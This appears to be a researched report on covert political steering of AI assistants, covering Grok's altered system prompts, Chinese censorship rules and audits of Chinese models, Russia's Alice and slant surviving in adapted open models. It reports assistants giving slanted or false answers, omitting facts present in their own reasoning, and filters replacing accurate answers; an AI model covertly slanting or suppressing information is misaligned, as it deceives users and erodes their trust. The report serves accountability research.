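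On 15 May, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company restored the earlier prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

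xAI did not publicly name the person responsible. Musk had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", so the instruction fitted his stated views, but nobody has shown that he ordered it. If xAI's account is correct, an employee misused the owner's access and the company never decided to steer its assistant.

### Did the steering fail, or was it just clumsy?

The instruction to Grok did not stay secret because the resulting remarks appeared in conversations about dogs and baseball, and anyone on X could read and share them. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa, in an assistant that people use privately, would have been much harder to notice. The episode does not show that steering fails to persuade, because nobody measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's mind.

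An earlier episode involving Grok suggests what a quieter change might look like. Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In February 2025, xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had shielded them from this criticism, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The company removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

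The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other methods, such as further training. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the change. Testers noticed the change only because they had Grok's earlier answers to compare. The prompts xAI now publishes would not reveal a slant that came from training. When someone asked for more openness about such methods, an xAI engineer replied "Good point".

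Owners' instructions can also have effects they did not intend. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was an unintended effect of telling Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives", though that wording comes from Grok itself. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after a directive from xAI encouraged it to make politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed the directive. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). The July directive prescribed a tone rather than a conclusion, so it looks more like a style instruction that went wrong than covert steering.

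The known Grok cases, like takedown reports, are a biased sample, because blunt instructions are more likely than subtle ones to lead to screenshots and news stories. The cases are good evidence that owners can change an assistant quickly, but they don't reliably indicate how often owners do so.

### What China requires of its assistants

China's rules for AI are public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the public (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). They must also screen for illegal content and retrain models to prevent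 it.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, describes the test a Chinese model has to pass. The company submits 2,000 questions, and the model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

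A model can therefore pass by either refusing or reciting the official position, but only the refusal is obvious to a user. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, distinguishes censorship from what the Communist Party calls guiding public opinion, which includes choosing the information people do get. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the report. A Chinese standards committee lists a sample test question under separatism that asks how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media.

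Such guidance counts as owner steering if the assistant does not disclose it. The regulations are public, but companies do not publish their keywords and test questions, and users abroad may not know the regulations exist.

### What tests of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But two of the other Chinese models were at least as accurate as the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

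The researchers also looked for other explanations. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main reason. The one Chinese model released before the rules took effect refused least, though its academic origins might explain that. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove the rules caused the censorship.

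Some of the suppression happens after the model has begun to work out an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, and the model sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In other cases, according to CEIAS, the model's answer omitted or reworded facts that appeared in its written reasoning.

The slant also affects questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was asked how Australia viewed the international order, its answer soon shifted to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The table shows how often content about China displaced the answer on the ten topics where this happened most.

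| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

These are the worst topics, and over all 40, excluding questions about Taiwan, the share in English was about 10%. Questions about food and geography mostly got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. CEIAS asked each question once in each language, had Claude score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have added its own instructions. An answer about Australia that turns into a party statement is unlikely to persuade many Australians.

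*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models it tested failed its benchmark on Taiwan. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English.

US government tests found lower rates. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. The rates for DeepSeek V3.1 were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI's evaluation of November 2025, which used more questions, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and it celebrated American dominance when it announced the DeepSeek results. Its 2026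 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give no censorship scores, so these figures cover only older models.

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report, gives examples of how DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, handled subjects that matter to Estonia. In 2023, China's ambassador to France said that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law. DeepSeek would not discuss the remark, while Western assistants summarised it and the Baltic states' reactions. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official position, although the question had not mentioned China.

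The Estonian service concludes that Beijing wants to instil a distorted world view in the West. Its examples are consistent with that aim, but users in Tallinn would get the same answers if a company had trained one model to satisfy domestic regulators and then offered it abroad.

### Russia's Alice

In January 2026, the research project Policy Genome published an audit of six assistants, including Alice, from the Russian search company Yandex. Policy Genome's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked them seven questions on Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. Alice endorsed the Kremlin's position in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English (Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*). In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026),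 in *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

The 86% figure is six questions out of seven. Res Publica reports that two evaluators scored the audit's 126 answers. A test this small cannot give a reliable rate for questions about the war in general, but the contrast between the two languages is too large to dismiss.

Samokhodskyi also recorded the screen as Alice answered the Bucha question in English. An accurate answer appeared, and a refusal replaced it seconds later. This suggests that the model could answer correctly and that a separate filter removed the answer. In an opinion article, *I tested Russia's AI*, he calls Alice an "information weapon", but his methodology note, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the audit does not aim to prove intent or causes.

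Training text could explain some of the Russian answers, since Russian state media produce much of the Russian-language text about the war that a model can learn from. This explanation is more likely for DeepSeek, because China's regulations do not require it to call the invasion a "special military operation". DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Yandex, however, is under direct pressure. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors in 2024, and Nilsson-Julien describes the company as heavily influenced by state censorship. *Sovereign Intelligence*, by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes the technology behind Alice as part of a wider Russian effort to build models under state supervision.

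Six out of seven is close to the 90% of answers that the referendum example assumed an owner would slant. But Samokhodskyi chose questions on which the Kremlin has a well-known position, and the tests of Chinese models found much lower rates outside the most sensitive topics. Each slanted answer may also have little effect, because Alice's users in Russia hear the same claims on television. Alice's main value to the government may be that people who doubt what they hear on television and check with Alice find nothing to contradict it. Sanctions and Western companies' restrictions leave them few other assistants to ask.

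### Do models favour their home countries?

A company's nationality does not reliably predict its assistant's opinions. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, especially when asked in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and territories.

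Mistral, a French model, did not favour Macron more than the other models did. Grok rated Zelensky very highly in March 2025, while Musk was publicly criticising him. The researchers suggest that models largely adopt the views in their training text, and that developers' restrictions then change some answers. DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi supports the suggestion about restrictions, because it included a reminder to avoid commenting on his domestic policies.

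These ratings do not measure how slanted a model's answers are, since a model can give Taiwan a high score and still state that it belongs to China. However, in an artificial setting, the researchers found that DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed more with false claims that flattered a leader when instructed to view that leader more favourably. An owner who wanted to promote a politician might therefore get some false praise without asking for it.

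### Chinese models under other names

Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and build on them. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 39% of the adapted models that developers created on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, in the first half of 2025. The licences often do not require a company to name the original model, so people may use a Chinese model without knowing it.

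Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign firms had adapted, and found official Chinese messages in all of them. Abeja, a Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one answer described itself as inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answers about some disputed islands depended on whether the question included their Chinese name.

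Retraining can also hide a slant without removing it. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslims built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer to an English question about Taiwan's history as "its own country". When the testers misspelled the phrase as "it's own country", NurAI replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. Removing a model's refusals may also leave the slant in its answers, because this only teaches the model to answer more questions.

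These tests were qualitative, with three attempts at each question, so they show that a slant can survive but not how often it does. Web search sometimes weakened the slant. The downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom, while Moonshot's online version, which could search the web, gave more balanced answers. On some other questions, the online version began to answer from international sources, then stopped and refused.

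An open model spreads a slant further than a Chinese app could, but Beijing loses control over the model. Beijing cannot add an instruction to a copy running in Osaka the week before a vote, and the Japanese company can retrain the model again. Other governments and companies can also add their own slant. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. The model described abuses in prisons the country ran in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic.

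### What restrains an owner in a democracy

An owner in a democracy has to worry about staff, competitors and customers. Engineers can refuse an instruction or leak it, and retraining a model usually takes more engineers than changing a prompt. Competitors have an interest in publicising a rival's mistakes. Sam Altman of OpenAI mocked xAI within a day or so of Grok's remarks about South Africa. In China, by contrast, rival assistants must follow the same rules, and the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

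These restraints work best when people can see the slant. xAI's promised reviews should stop an employee from changing the prompt without approval, but not an owner who approves the change. Competitors and outside auditors see only the assistant's answers. Customers who barely notice a slant have little reason to leave, as the UBI trial suggested.

Lawsuits face a similar difficulty. A company that advertises a neutral assistant and secretly slants it might be liable for deceiving its customers. But a voter who sued would have to discover the slant and show what harm it did. In the United States, the company could also argue that the Constitution protects its assistant's political answers as speech.

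Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that hid the flood study on its owner's orders might meet the first condition. Proving the others would be much harder, because the measured effects are small averages over many people and nobody can identify the voters who changed their minds.

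The Act's transparency rules are also limited. Colville and colleagues point out that users must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI, but not which model it runs on, and they want the law to require companies to name the model. A company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier duties than one that deploys it unchanged, which gives companies a reason to leave an inherited slant in place.

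In December 2025, the White House issued guidance that AI tools bought by the government should be "truthful" and "ideologically neutral", according to Siskind in *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*. The guidance covers government purchases, so it does not directly protect the public. It also gives officials influence over what counts as neutral, and a company that depends on federal contracts has reason to accept their view. Officials could use that influence to slant assistants by privately demanding particular answers.
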